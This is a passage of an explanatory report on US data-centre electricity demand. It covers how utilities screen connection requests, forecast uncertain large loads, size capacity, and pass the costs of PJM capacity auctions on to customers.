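Of the surveyed electricity executives, 81% reported detailed discussions with data-centre customers, but only 43% reported a clear screening process. Discussion is a weak test because it costs the developer almost nothing. The Capgemini Research Institute recommends deposits, "truthful MW" declarations, penalties for requesting too much, and milestones that release the capacity of stalled projects to others. The Ohio results most directly support deposits, along with proof of land, which isn't on the institute's list.

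Rules for power stations already include milestones. FERC's Order No. 2023 requires US grid operators to study proposed generators in groups, with deposits, proof of site control and penalties for withdrawing late. It does not cover data centres. In Great Britain, a reform that the energy regulator Ofgem approved in April 2025 gives priority to projects that can show they are ready, for instance by holding rights to their land.

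Disclosure rules can miss overlapping requests when different developers file them. Suppose a technology company wants one 500 MW site and invites three developers to compete for it. Each owns different land and files one request. All three can truthfully declare that they have no other request for the project, yet together they ask for 1,500 MW, and at most 500 MW will serve that customer. A large deposit would still at least make the developers reluctant to commit before they know who has won.

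Developers file requests in several places partly because they can't tell where power is available. Utilities could also help by publishing regularly updated maps of spare grid capacity, as the institute recommends. Only a third of the electricity executives said their organisations identify and promote sites that are ready for data centres. However, making requests easier to file without asking for any commitment would probably bring in more of them.

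Developers object mainly to the length and rigidity of the commitments. In Ohio, technology companies and the Data Center Coalition wanted shorter contracts and more flexibility in how quickly a site's load must grow. The tariff requires at least half of the contracted capacity in the first year and 90% by the fourth. The rule on delays also favours AEP Ohio. A developer that is more than 12 months late may have to repay the whole cost of the connection, even if the cause is a missing transformer. If AEP Ohio is late, the customer can ask the regulator to adjust the length of its contract.

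Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement and proposed an alternative. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that their version would have moved more of the costs onto household bills. The manufacturers' association, which thought AEP Ohio was exaggerating demand, also opposed the tariff. It called the terms discriminatory and feared that utilities would impose similar ones on other industries that use a lot of power.

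Some developers accept tougher entry conditions. Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara were among the companies that accepted Governor Abbott's standards within a week of his order. A company that is ready to build gains if less serious rivals ahead of it in the queue lose their places.

The Buckeye Institute warns that Ohio's terms could drive investment to other states. The contracts for 5.6 GW show that many developers will accept the terms, but some of the load that left may have gone to other states. Developers will find it harder to avoid such terms as more states adopt them. According to Utility Dive, regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved tariffs for large customers of American Electric Power's utilities, and similar proposals are pending in states including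 Michigan.

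## How utilities forecast data-centre demand and how far they miss

Requiring deposits and proof of land shortens a utility's list of requests, but the utility still has to forecast load for each future year from that list. Even a signed contract doesn't fix how much power the customer will draw each year.

### Why past trends are a poor guide

Forecasters have traditionally relied on regression, a statistical method that estimates how load has moved with other quantities in the past. In simplified form:

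load = a + b × temperature + c × economic output + d × population

The forecaster estimates a, b, c and d from past years, then enters the weather, output and population expected for a future year. This works well for millions of homes and shops, because the equation only has to predict their average behaviour.

*Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a December study for ESIG, the association of grid engineers, gives two reasons why the method fails for data centres. Their growth doesn't follow population or economic growth, and few utilities have enough past data centres to estimate a trend. Size makes both problems worse. A utility with a 3,000 MW peak that grows 1% a year expects 30 MW more next year. A single 300 MW data centre adds ten years' worth of growth at once, which the equation would not have predicted.

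Even long records may be of limited use to a utility. Utilities in Northern Virginia, Silicon Valley and Texas have more than a decade of data, but mostly from sites much smaller than those developers now propose. Projects of 1 GW or more account for about half of the data-centre load planned for the next several years. Many forecasters therefore still use regression for ordinary customers but add the large projects individually.

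### Adding up the projects

The project-based method gives each request a weight:

expected load = sum over all projects of (requested MW × probability of completion × share of ramp reached × utilisation)

The ramp is the period of months or years between a site's opening and its full load. Utilisation is the share of the requested power that the finished site draws at its peak. Suppose a 300 MW request has a 50% chance of completion, would reach 40% of its full load in 2030 and would have a utilisation of 70%. It adds 42 MW to the 2030 forecast, although the site will draw 84 MW if it is completed and nothing if it is not.

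The California Energy Commission, a state agency whose forecasts guide the state's utilities and grid operator, sets the probability of completion by how far a project has got. It uses low, middle and high values:

| Stage of the project | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement for electricity service | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | Not counted | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry only | Not counted | Not counted | 10% |

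The commission then multiplies the result by a utilisation rate of 67%, which it took from one utility's records. If a developer gives no schedule, the commission assumes that load rises in a straight line over seven years. If a project has no signed agreement, the commission moves it to 2028 or later.

If developers have requested 1,000 MW at each of the three stages, the expected load at the end of the ramp is 335 MW using the low values, 690 MW using the middle values and 1,072 MW using the high values. The same list of projects can therefore produce a high forecast more than three times the low one.

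Assumptions about how quickly a site reaches full load matter almost as much in the early years. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, assumes that a data centre adds 20% of its peak load each year. Three years after opening, a 1,000 MW site would draw 600 MW under MISO's assumption and 429 MW under California's. Dominion Energy has found that cloud companies take three to five years to reach full load, while data centres that rent space to several tenants take five to seven. Sites also open late. ERCOT measured an average delay of 218 days and considered adding a 180-day delay to its forecast.

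Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and other cities, counted 20 GW of large projects with financial and construction commitments. It multiplied that by an average utilisation of 70% to get 14 GW. But its forecast runs to 2040, and the sites will open at different times and fill up gradually, so neither figure is a good guide to Exelon's load in 2030.

Exelon also left out 45 GW of requests that had no contract. If developers completed a tenth of that capacity, the projects would add 3.15 GW at the same utilisation, more than a fifth of the 14 GW. Leaving out every uncertain project protects a utility from building too much, but makes the forecast too low if any go ahead.

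### Few, large and correlated

A weighted sum gives one number, which can hide a wide range of outcomes. Suppose that a utility has ten requests of 300 MW, each with a 50% chance of completion and a utilisation of 70%, and that all the finished sites have completed their ramps:

expected load = 10 × 300 MW × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1,050 MW

Each project will draw either 210 MW or nothing, so its standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically falls from the average, is 105 MW. The standard deviation of the total depends on whether the projects succeed or fail independently:

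10 projects, independent: 105 MW × √10 ≈ 332 MW

10 projects, correlation of 0.3: 105 MW × √(10 + 10 × 9 × 0.3) ≈ 639 MW

If the utility instead has a hundred requests of 30 MW with the same odds, the expected load is still 1,050 MW, but the spread is much smaller:

100 projects, independent: 10.5 MW × √100 = 105 MW

With ten independent projects, there is about a 17% chance that three or fewer go ahead and demand is 630 MW or less. There is an equal chance that seven or more go ahead and demand is at least 1,470 MW. The utility's forecast can therefore miss by 40% even if every probability in it was right.

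Splitting the load into smaller projects reduces the uncertainty much less if the projects are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the hundred small projects have a standard deviation of about 582 MW, not far below the 639 MW for ten large ones. A utility can therefore trust a weighted sum when it has many small, independent projects, but should plan for a wide range when it has a few large ones or when its projects all depend on the same things.

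A shortage of chips or transformers delays many data-centre projects at once, and a fall in AI spending could cancel many at once. Wilson and Meyer warn that these shared causes could make small errors in each utility's forecast add up to a large national error.

Duplicate requests can make each utility's forecast wrong even when the national total is right. Suppose a developer asks four utilities for 500 MW and will build at one of them. If each utility gives the request a 25% weight, each adds 125 MW to its forecast. The national total of 500 MW is correct, but three utilities have planned for 125 MW too much and the fourth for 375 MW too little. If each gives it a 50% weight, the national total is also wrong, at 1,000 MW, twice what it should be.

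### Simulating thousands of futures

Some utilities show the range of possible demand with a Monte Carlo simulation. For each project, the simulation randomly selects whether the project goes ahead, when it opens, how fast it grows and how much power it uses. It adds up the demand from all the projects and repeats the process thousands of times, so the planner can see how often the total falls within any given range.

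Georgia Power does this and condenses the results into a few scenarios. It also assumes a range of possible delays, based on past delays to projects in its territory. The utility forecasts that its peak load will grow 45%, from 17.8 GW in 2025 to 25.8 GW in 2030.

Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, gave ESIG fuller results from its 2024 forecast. New large customers added between 600 and 1,200 MW by 2030 in 73% of its simulations, less in 12% and more in 14%. Santee Cooper's staff set the probabilities for the simulations by scoring each project on its land, permits, financing and access to transmission lines.

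The accuracy of such a simulation depends on those probabilities, and utilities rarely have enough past projects to estimate them well. It also depends on whether the model accounts for projects failing together. In the example of ten 300 MW requests, a simulation that treated each one as independent would produce a spread of 332 MW when the true figure might be 639 MW. The precise-looking percentages would then make the forecast seem more reliable than it is.

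Scenarios without probabilities can be misleading too. MISO's low, middle and high forecasts assume that data-centre load grows 13%, 14% and 15% a year, so after five years the high case is only 9% above the low one. In the California example above, the high case was 220% above the low one.

### Nine findings about current practice

Seventeen forecasting organisations explained their methods to Wilson and Meyer and their team, who also reviewed more than two dozen forecasts. They reached nine findings:

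1. Forecasting methods for large customers are inconsistent and hard for outsiders to check.
2. Data from customers and past records aren't yet good enough for accurate forecasts.
3. Utilities discount uncertain projects with weights, or exclude those below some threshold.
4. Some forecasts treat very different kinds of large customers alike.
5. Data centres are more uncertain than other large customers.
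6. Developers generally don't tell utilities about the other sites they are considering.
7. Most forecasts give exact locations only for projects under contract.
8. New tariffs are reducing the uncertainty.
9. Few forecasts consider whether customers could cut or shift their use.

A utility may announce that it expects 500 MW from 1,500 MW of requests without explaining how it reached that figure. If the requests are for three sites of 500 MW each, it might expect one full-size site or three sites that each use a third of the power they requested. The first case requires one large connection, and the second requires three smaller ones.

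Forecasters told the team that they have little confidence in data-centre customers' figures, even after a customer signs a contract. A company that rents out data-centre space may not know who its tenants will be, so it asks for the most power they could need. Forecasters trust figures from factories and mines more, because these projects take longer to plan and utilities have often served similar ones before.

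The team also looked for forecasts that allow for customers leaving or cutting back after reaching full load, and found none. In effect, the forecasters all assumed that a data centre, once full, would keep running steadily. A utility could therefore predict the 2030 load correctly and still misjudge the 2040 load.

### How the forecasts have changed

American forecasts of growth have risen quickly. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies, added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC, along with some later updates. The totals below all cover the same five years:

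| Year of the forecast | Expected growth in US peak demand, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

Growth of 166 GW would raise the national peak by 20%. Data centres account for about 55% of that growth, or roughly 90 GW. Grid Strategies estimated this share because many utilities don't break down their forecasts by type of customer.

The consultancy thinks the 90 GW is about 25 GW too high. One of its benchmarks was a 65 GW projection by the investment bank TD Cowen, based on expected chip shipments. Another was the research company Cleanview's list of about 60 GW of data centres due to open before 2029. The list may be incomplete. Chip shipments are a useful check because they don't count a project more than once when its developer files it with several utilities.

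TD Cowen made its projection in mid-2024, however, and a newer one is higher. BloombergNEF's chip-based model puts total US data-centre demand, including existing sites, at about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). If existing sites drew about 30 GW in 2025, the model would imply growth of 88 GW by 2030, almost the same as the utilities' 90 GW. The case that utilities are overestimating national growth is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, although individual utilities' forecasts may still be far off.

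Other forecasts are much lower. The Capgemini Research Institute cites a US Department of Energy forecast of 20 GW of new data-centre load by 2030.

In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecasts of peak demand through 2032, partly because it had vetted requests from data centres and other large customers more carefully, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. Lower expected demand from these customers cut the forecast for summer 2026 by 0.7%, or about 1.1 GW on a peak of some 154 GW, and lower expectations for the economy and electric vehicles cut it by another 0.6%. PJM still expects strong growth over the 20 years its forecast covers, and the cut is small compared with the rise of about 30 GW by 2030 in its 2025 forecast.

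ERCOT has made much larger corrections. In 2025 the companies that own Texas's transmission lines submitted forecasts totalling 117 GW of large loads in 2030, which ERCOT cut by 59% to 48 GW. ERCOT also considered the next round of forecasts wrong.

Even 48 GW is six times an outside projection. S&P Global (2026) expects data-centre demand in ERCOT's region to grow from about 2.2 GW in 2025 to 4 GW in 2026, and possibly to 8 GW by 2030. ERCOT's figure also covers factories and other large customers, but that probably explains little of the difference, because data centres make up almost 90% of the Texas queue.

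### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A revision shows that forecasters changed their expectations, but measuring a forecast's error requires comparing it with the actual load. Very few such comparisons exist for large customers, and Wilson and Meyer found none published, even by utilities that publish checks on the rest of their forecasts. Most utilities made no separate forecast for large customers until 2023 or 2024, so many could not make their first comparisons until 2026 or 2027.

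ERCOT has published the most useful figures so far. Only 55.4% of the large projects that it expected to be in service in 2024 were running by February 2025. The actual load of data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 was 49.8% of the requested amount. If both rates applied to the same group of projects, 1,000 MW of requests would have produced about 276 MW of load.

These rates probably understate the final load, because some of the late projects will have opened since and many of the data centres were still filling up. But a planner who used the requested amounts to forecast the load in early 2025 would have been far off.

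The forecasts also depend heavily on the assumed utilisation rate. For 20 GW of completed projects, Exelon's rate of 70% gives 14 GW, California's 67% gives 13.4 GW and ERCOT's 49.8% gives about 10 GW. The choice of rate can therefore change the forecast by about 4 GW, even when there is no doubt about which projects will go ahead.

### Forecasting too little

Forecasters have also underestimated growth in demand. The 2022 forecasts of 24 GW of national growth now look much too low. Even if only half of the 166 GW forecast in 2025 arrives, the 2022 forecasts will have been 59 GW short.

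Dominion Energy used to forecast demand by weighting its contracts, but found the results too low. It now uses more than 11 years of customer records to build a separate statistical model for each of its seven largest data-centre customers, and an eighth for all the others. This returns to the method of extending past trends, which Dominion can do because it has far more experience with data centres than most utilities. Its new forecast still stays well below the total of its contracts until the mid-2030s.

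A low forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling. STACK Infrastructure, a data-centre company, complained that Silicon Valley Power had planned for much less load than the company requested at a site that was already complete. STACK said it couldn't fully lease the building because there wasn't enough power. A later comparison would show low use at this site and seem to confirm the utility's forecast, even though the power shortage had helped cause the low use.

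Oncor, a Texas utility that owns power lines, faced a similar circular problem. It had traditionally signed connection agreements only when it could give a date for service, and for many new customers it couldn't do so until regulators and ERCOT had dealt with the necessary transmission projects. A forecast that counted only signed agreements would have left out the customers who needed those projects. Oncor therefore also counts customers who have taken at least two concrete steps, such as proving control of a site or paying for studies.

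Project lists also get shorter in later years, because few developers have filed plans for the mid-2030s. In the national totals, annual growth in peak demand falls from 30 GW in 2030 to 12 GW in 2033. In BloombergNEF's model, data centres alone add about 30 GW a year over that period. Part of the slowdown in utilities' forecasts may therefore reflect how far ahead developers file plans, rather than utilities expecting growth to slow.

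The best-known earlier forecasting mistake was an overestimate. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid could power the internet economy within a decade. But US electricity use grew only 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% a year in the 2010s, according to slides from a 2026 conference of NASEO, the association of US state energy officials. The Capgemini Research Institute puts data centres' share of US power at 4.4% in 2023.

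Internet use grew enormously, but equipment became more efficient. The amount of computing possible per unit of energy doubled about every 18 months for several decades. In 2018 data centres still used only about 1% of the world's electricity, even though internet traffic had tripled and their workload had more than doubled.

This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate growth in computing without allowing for efficiency gains. It isn't strong evidence that today's forecasts are too high, since data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025 despite more efficient chips. Cheaper computing can also lead people to use more of it.

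### Who checks the forecasts

Governments have begun to review utilities' forecasts more closely, because high forecasts can raise prices before any data centre opens. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act lets regulators examine demand forecasts before the forecasts push up the price of generating capacity. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bipartisan bill to improve demand forecasting. EPSA, a trade association of power producers, welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026).

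A state regulator can ask what evidence supports a utility's weights. It is less able to find duplicate requests, because the other request for the same project may be in a different state. FERC can look across states, and in September 2025 its chairman, David Rosner, asked the regional grid operators how they screen large projects, estimate actual use and avoid counting requests twice.

### What AI can add

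The Capgemini Research Institute, which recommends AI-based planning tools, also asked electricity executives how their companies use AI. Some 45% said they use AI or machine learning to optimise the grid and keep it reliable. Only 16% said they do this with AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Both figures include pilots and trials, so routine use is lower.

Load forecasting is the most common use of AI. Among the 341 executives whose companies use AI, 60% said they use it to forecast load or predict demand. That is about 205 people, or a third of the 612 surveyed.

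At least 64 of the 205 executives who reported using AI for load forecasting also said they can't accurately forecast the expansion of data centres. This is the minimum because about 471 of all 612 executives said they can't, and only 407 didn't report using AI for load forecasting. AI may still help those 64, since their forecasts might have been worse without it. It is also unclear whether they use AI to predict tomorrow's load or to predict which campuses developers will build.

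The institute's best example is of forecasting demand over the next few hours or days. During a heatwave in 2024, older models at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec failed to predict an unusual pattern in demand, and staff had to adjust the forecasts manually by about 1,500 MW. Hydro-Québec reported that its AI model predicted the pattern correctly. One success doesn't show how large the model's errors are on other days, but short-term forecasting suits machine learning because the customers are already connected, the utility has years of records, and every hour adds a new result to learn from.

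Predicting which projects will go ahead is much harder to learn, because each project provides only one result, often after several years. AEP Ohio had 36 sites in its queue after developers paid for studies. If it eventually learned that half of those projects had succeeded, the 95% margin of error on the success rate would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.16

The true rate could then be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, even if the projects were independent and future ones were just like them. A more capable AI model would have just as few results to work from, and new tariffs or chips could make those results out of date.

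The institute also quotes Jason Jackson, a programme director at Siemens Energy, who says AI-based tools are "proving very effective" for five-year energy forecasts, but it gives no error figures for them. A forecast made in 2025 for 2030 can't be fully checked until then, and a five-year forecast of total consumption may be accurate without predicting individual data centres.

AI could be more useful for long-term forecasts if it searched for information that forecasters now miss. MISO already lowers the probability it assigns to a project when the same customer files matching blueprints in several places, and it follows news reports and financial filings for signs of new projects. Software could make such comparisons across thousands of applications and permits, but it would need documents that utilities seldom share with one another because their customers want them kept confidential.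 Wilson and Meyer recommend a national database of anonymised results from past projects, which would provide more data for both AI models and simpler statistical methods.

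## What a wrong forecast costs and who pays

Better forecasting would narrow the range of possible demand, but a utility would still have to choose how much to build within that range. If it builds too much, it may own stranded assets, which are plants or lines that someone must still pay for even though the expected customers never arrive. If it builds too little, new customers wait longer for power, prices rise and the grid may run short.

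### Why the same executives fear both

Most electricity executives in the January 2026 survey worry about both building too much and having too little supply. The Capgemini Research Institute reports that 60% see stranded assets from speculative projects as a challenge, and 70% say the same of the risk of over-planning. It also reports that 77% expect data-centre demand to grow faster than they can expand supply, and 68% expect a shortfall in their region within three to five years.

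Since 70% and 68% add up to 138%, at least 38% of the 612 executives, or about 230 people, agreed both that over-planning is a growing challenge and that their region will run short. Some may have agreed with whatever statement they read, but the two fears are compatible. An executive who thinks demand could be anywhere from 500 to 1,500 MW has reason to fear that building for 1,000 MW will prove too much or too little.

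A utility can also build both too much and too little. It may have an idle substation in one county while a developer in the next county waits for a connection. It may also be short of power in 2028 and have too much in 2035, or have enough lines but too few power stations.

### How much to build when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let c_u be the cost of being one megawatt short and c_o the cost of having one megawatt too many. Suppose a utility plans to build Q megawatts and is considering one more. The extra megawatt saves c_u if demand turns out higher than Q and wastes c_o if it doesn't. The utility should keep adding capacity until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

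c_u × probability that demand exceeds Q = c_o × probability that it does not

Rearranging gives the best capacity:

probability that demand is at most Q = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the shortage cost is 3 ÷ 4 of the two costs combined, so the utility should build enough to meet demand in 75% of the possible outcomes.

The earlier example of ten 300 MW requests had an expected demand of 1,050 MW. The standard deviation was 332 MW if the projects were independent and 639 MW if they tended to succeed or fail together. In a normal distribution, the 75% point lies about 0.674 standard deviations above the average:

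independent projects: 1,050 + 0.674 × 332 ≈ 1,274 MW

correlated projects: 1,050 + 0.674 × 639 ≈ 1,481 MW

Expected demand is the same in both cases, but the greater uncertainty alone justifies building another 207 MW.

If a surplus megawatt costs $100,000 a year and a missing one costs $300,000, forecast errors still cost an average of about $42 million a year in the independent case and $81 million in the correlated one, even with the best choice of extra capacity. Information that reduced the standard deviation from 639 to 332 MW would be worth about $39 million a year to this utility and its customers.

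The best capacity depends heavily on the costs of surplus and shortage. If a surplus were three times as costly as a shortage, the best capacity would be 826 MW in the independent case and 619 MW in the correlated one, so more uncertainty would justify building less. People disagree about the costs because they bear different ones. A household may have to pay for an idle power station, while a developer loses rent for every month that a finished building has no electricity.

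The formula treats demand and capacity as continuous, although both come in blocks. With ten independent projects that each draw 210 MW or nothing, the exact answer is 1,260 MW, enough for six of them. The formula also assumes that every missing megawatt costs the same. The first missing megawatt may only delay a data centre's opening, whereas a deep shortage could force the utility to cut off homes.

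More importantly, the formula leaves out time by allowing only one decision. A utility can build in stages, starting with enough for the most likely projects and leaving room for more equipment. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, Exelon reported a 33 GW pipeline of data-centre load in 2025 but expected only 10% of it to be operating by 2028, a third by 2030 and about three quarters by 2034. Exelon therefore has time to learn more before it builds for much of that load. But waiting works badly for power plants and lines that take longer to build than the data centres they serve.

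### Planning lines for sites that may never open

The formula also ignores location, which matters a great deal for power lines. In *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026) tested several ways of planning lines on a simplified 21-node model of the Mid-Atlantic grid. The model includes seven possible data centres of 3,000 MW each, each of which either opens at full size or never opens.

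One approach is to build for all seven sites. Another is screening, which means building only for sites whose probability of opening passes a threshold, much as many utilities do now. The third, stochastic planning, is to weight every combination of sites by its probability and look for the plan with the lowest expected cost. That cost is the annual investment plus $10,000 for every megawatt-hour that customers need but don't receive.

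In one case, five sites each had an 80% chance of opening and two had a 10% chance. The table gives the results if the five likely sites and one of the unlikely ones open:

| Planning method | Annual investment | Electricity not supplied in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build for all seven | $43.6 million | None |
| Build for the five likely sites | $3.3 million | 121,198 MWh |
| Stochastic planning | $18.5 million | 5,555 MWh |

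At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the shortage would cost about $1.2 billion under the screening plan and $56 million under the stochastic one.

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 397 sets of probabilities. The average total cost was $31 million a year for stochastic planning, $44 million for building everything, and $73 million to $499 million for screening, depending on the threshold. When the researchers gave the planner the wrong probabilities, the average cost of stochastic planning rose to $37 million, still less than building everything, while screening cost $217 million to $701 million. Rough estimates of each project's chances can therefore be more useful than a strict yes-or-no screen.

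Screening does so badly partly because shortages are extremely expensive in the model. Building for all seven sites costs as much each year as failing to supply 4,355 MWh, which one 3,000 MW site would use in less than an hour and a half. A real utility could make an unexpected data centre wait for its line, which would cost less, and the developer would bear most of that cost. The results are therefore better evidence against ignoring unlikely projects than for building lines to all of them.

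The model also treats the projects as independent and leaves out generation costs and the risk of equipment failures. On a second test grid, with 200 MW sites, stochastic planning was again the cheapest, at $52 million. But light screening cost $74 million, less than the $81 million cost of building for every site.

### How a forecast raises prices in PJM

PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, doesn't build power stations. It holds capacity auctions, in which it pays owners to keep their plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The forecast determines how much it tries to buy:

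capacity required = forecast peak demand × a requirement factor

PJM needs 156,013 MW of capacity for the year starting in June 2028, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). To calculate this, PJM multiplied its forecast of peak demand by 0.9401. This factor can be below 1 even though PJM targets a 20% reserve margin, because PJM first discounts every plant's capacity for breakdowns and bad weather.

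PJM compares the offers with a curve that sets a higher price when capacity is scarcer, and it usually pays every accepted plant the same price. A higher forecast can therefore raise payments to plants that have been running for decades. In the latest auction, each extra dollar per megawatt per day would have cost about $50 million over the year.

| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Total payments | Reserve margin (target) |
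|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement. PJM says it won't necessarily fail to meet demand, but with slimmer reserves it will run a greater risk of doing so.

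A temporary cap held the price at $325. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and total payments rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more capacity. Plant owners had already sold nearly everything they offered, and the auction took place 23 months before the supply year, which left little time to build a power station. The simulation used the offers owners made under the cap, and PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment.

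New plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW, or 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought in the auction. If the forecast proves too high, the error will mainly transfer money from customers to the owners of existing plants in this market, and few new plants will stand idle. Some customers avoid the auction price because their suppliers own plants or have separate contracts.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres. For the last four auctions combined, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These totals cover both data centres already running and planned ones in the forecast.

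The previous auction, in December 2025, left PJM about 6.5 GW short for 2027/28, which PJM blamed on the surge in data-centre load and on supply-chain problems. In January 2026, PJM cut its demand forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, too late to change the auction price. Utility Dive reported that the cut reduced the shortfall to about 2.6 GW.

Capacity made up about 16% of PJM's $67 billion in wholesale costs in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Wholesale costs had reached $56.7 billion by August 2026, and data-centre load accounted for 9% of them (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

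Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that higher bills come mainly from PJM's auction design and its models of supply and demand, and less from data centres. They estimate that modelling errors cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model to clients. Both their argument and the monitor's estimate can be right, because in a tight market either less demand or a lower requirement would reduce the price. Adding the two sums together could count some of the same dollars twice.

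### How regulated utilities recover their costs

In much of the United States, one regulated company owns both the power stations and the network. Even where generators compete, as in most of PJM, the companies that own the wires are regulated. A state regulator sets their prices to bring in a total called the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × investment not yet paid off

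Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant with a 40-year life and an allowed return of 7%. In the first year, customers pay $25 million in depreciation and $70 million in return, plus the running costs. If the data centre that needed the plant never opens and the utility has a million other customers, those customers pay an average of $95 each that year, plus any running costs. The charge falls slowly as they pay off the plant.

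The regulator can refuse to let the utility charge customers for an unnecessary plant, and then shareholders take the loss. The Capgemini Research Institute warns that customers may still pay, because the loss weakens the utility's finances.

These rules affect which error a company is more likely to make. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to accept a high forecast if it expects the regulator to approve the cost. An independent generator bears its own losses, so it has more reason to hold back. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) finds that uncertain data centre growth and possible changes to the auction make investment in new supply unappealing. Uncertainty about demand can therefore contribute to a shortage even while customers pay very high prices. Xie and colleagues note that companies may also delay or shrink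 projects when they can't pass stranded costs on to other customers.

### Contracts that move the risk

A utility can reduce the risk to other customers by making the data centre promise to pay even if it uses less power than planned. The usual tool is a minimum bill:

annual payment = price per MW × the larger of (actual peak, minimum share × contracted capacity)

Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on equipment for a 500 MW site and charges $100,000 per megawatt. If the site draws only 250 MW, it pays $25 million and other customers have to cover the other $25 million. If the utility bills the site for at least 80% of the 500 MW, the site pays for 400 MW, or $40 million, and other customers cover $10 million.

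The length of the contract matters as much as the minimum payment. If the equipment lasts 40 years and customers pay it off evenly, 70% of the original cost is still unpaid after a 12-year contract, the longest term in AEP Ohio's tariff. Other customers avoid paying the rest only if the data centre stays or another customer takes over the capacity.

An exit fee covers part of the gap if the data centre leaves early. AEP Ohio's fee, equal to three years of minimum payments, would be $120 million in this example, which gives the utility about three years to find a replacement customer. A fee is worth little if the customer has gone bankrupt, so AEP Ohio asks financially weaker companies for collateral.

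Meta's agreement with Entergy Louisiana goes further by linking particular power stations to one customer. The state's regulator approved three gas-fired units for the Hyperion campus and up to 1.5 GW of solar power. According to Xie and colleagues, Meta's contract commits it to cover the revenue requirement of these plants. If its servers use half the expected power, Meta still owes the fixed costs while the contract lasts. If Entergy builds more plants for the expansion to 5 GW, its other customers would need similar terms to protect them from the cost.

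Local contracts do less to protect customers from PJM's capacity prices. A data centre in Ohio may have a strict minimum bill for its local network, but including its planned load in PJM's forecast can still raise the auction price for customers in New Jersey.

### The dispute over who should pay

Consumer advocates object that households are paying for capacity to serve data centres that may never open. They also fear that those that do open will make the grid less reliable for everyone. In November 2025 the market monitor asked FERC to stop PJM from connecting data centres unless PJM could secure enough generation for them. Canary Media reported that state consumer advocates and environmental groups had made similar proposals.

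The monitor wants large new customers to arrange their own generation. PJM would hold a separate auction for 15-year contracts for those that can't, according to Utility Dive. The monitor has argued that requiring large new customers to arrange their own generation would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data-centre forecasts on other customers, the American Public Power Association reported. Data centres already running would still affect prices.

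PJM chose to make a one-time "backstop" purchase of extra capacity alongside the ordinary auction, with an initial target of 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the latest auction price, the 6,170 MW difference would cost about $730 million a year, and capacity from new plants could well cost more.

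FERC approved only part of PJM's plan in September 2026 because it had concerns about how the costs would be divided (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM filed a new version on 29 October and aims to open bidding on 1 March 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*, 2026). Under the framework, any leftover costs would go to the companies that supply retail customers, and each state would decide how to split them between households, data centres and other customers, POWER Magazine reports.

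The ordinary auction also remains in dispute. State ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies pledged at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres' energy and infrastructure needs. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He argues that a separate auction would also help the companies by giving them a reliable supply.

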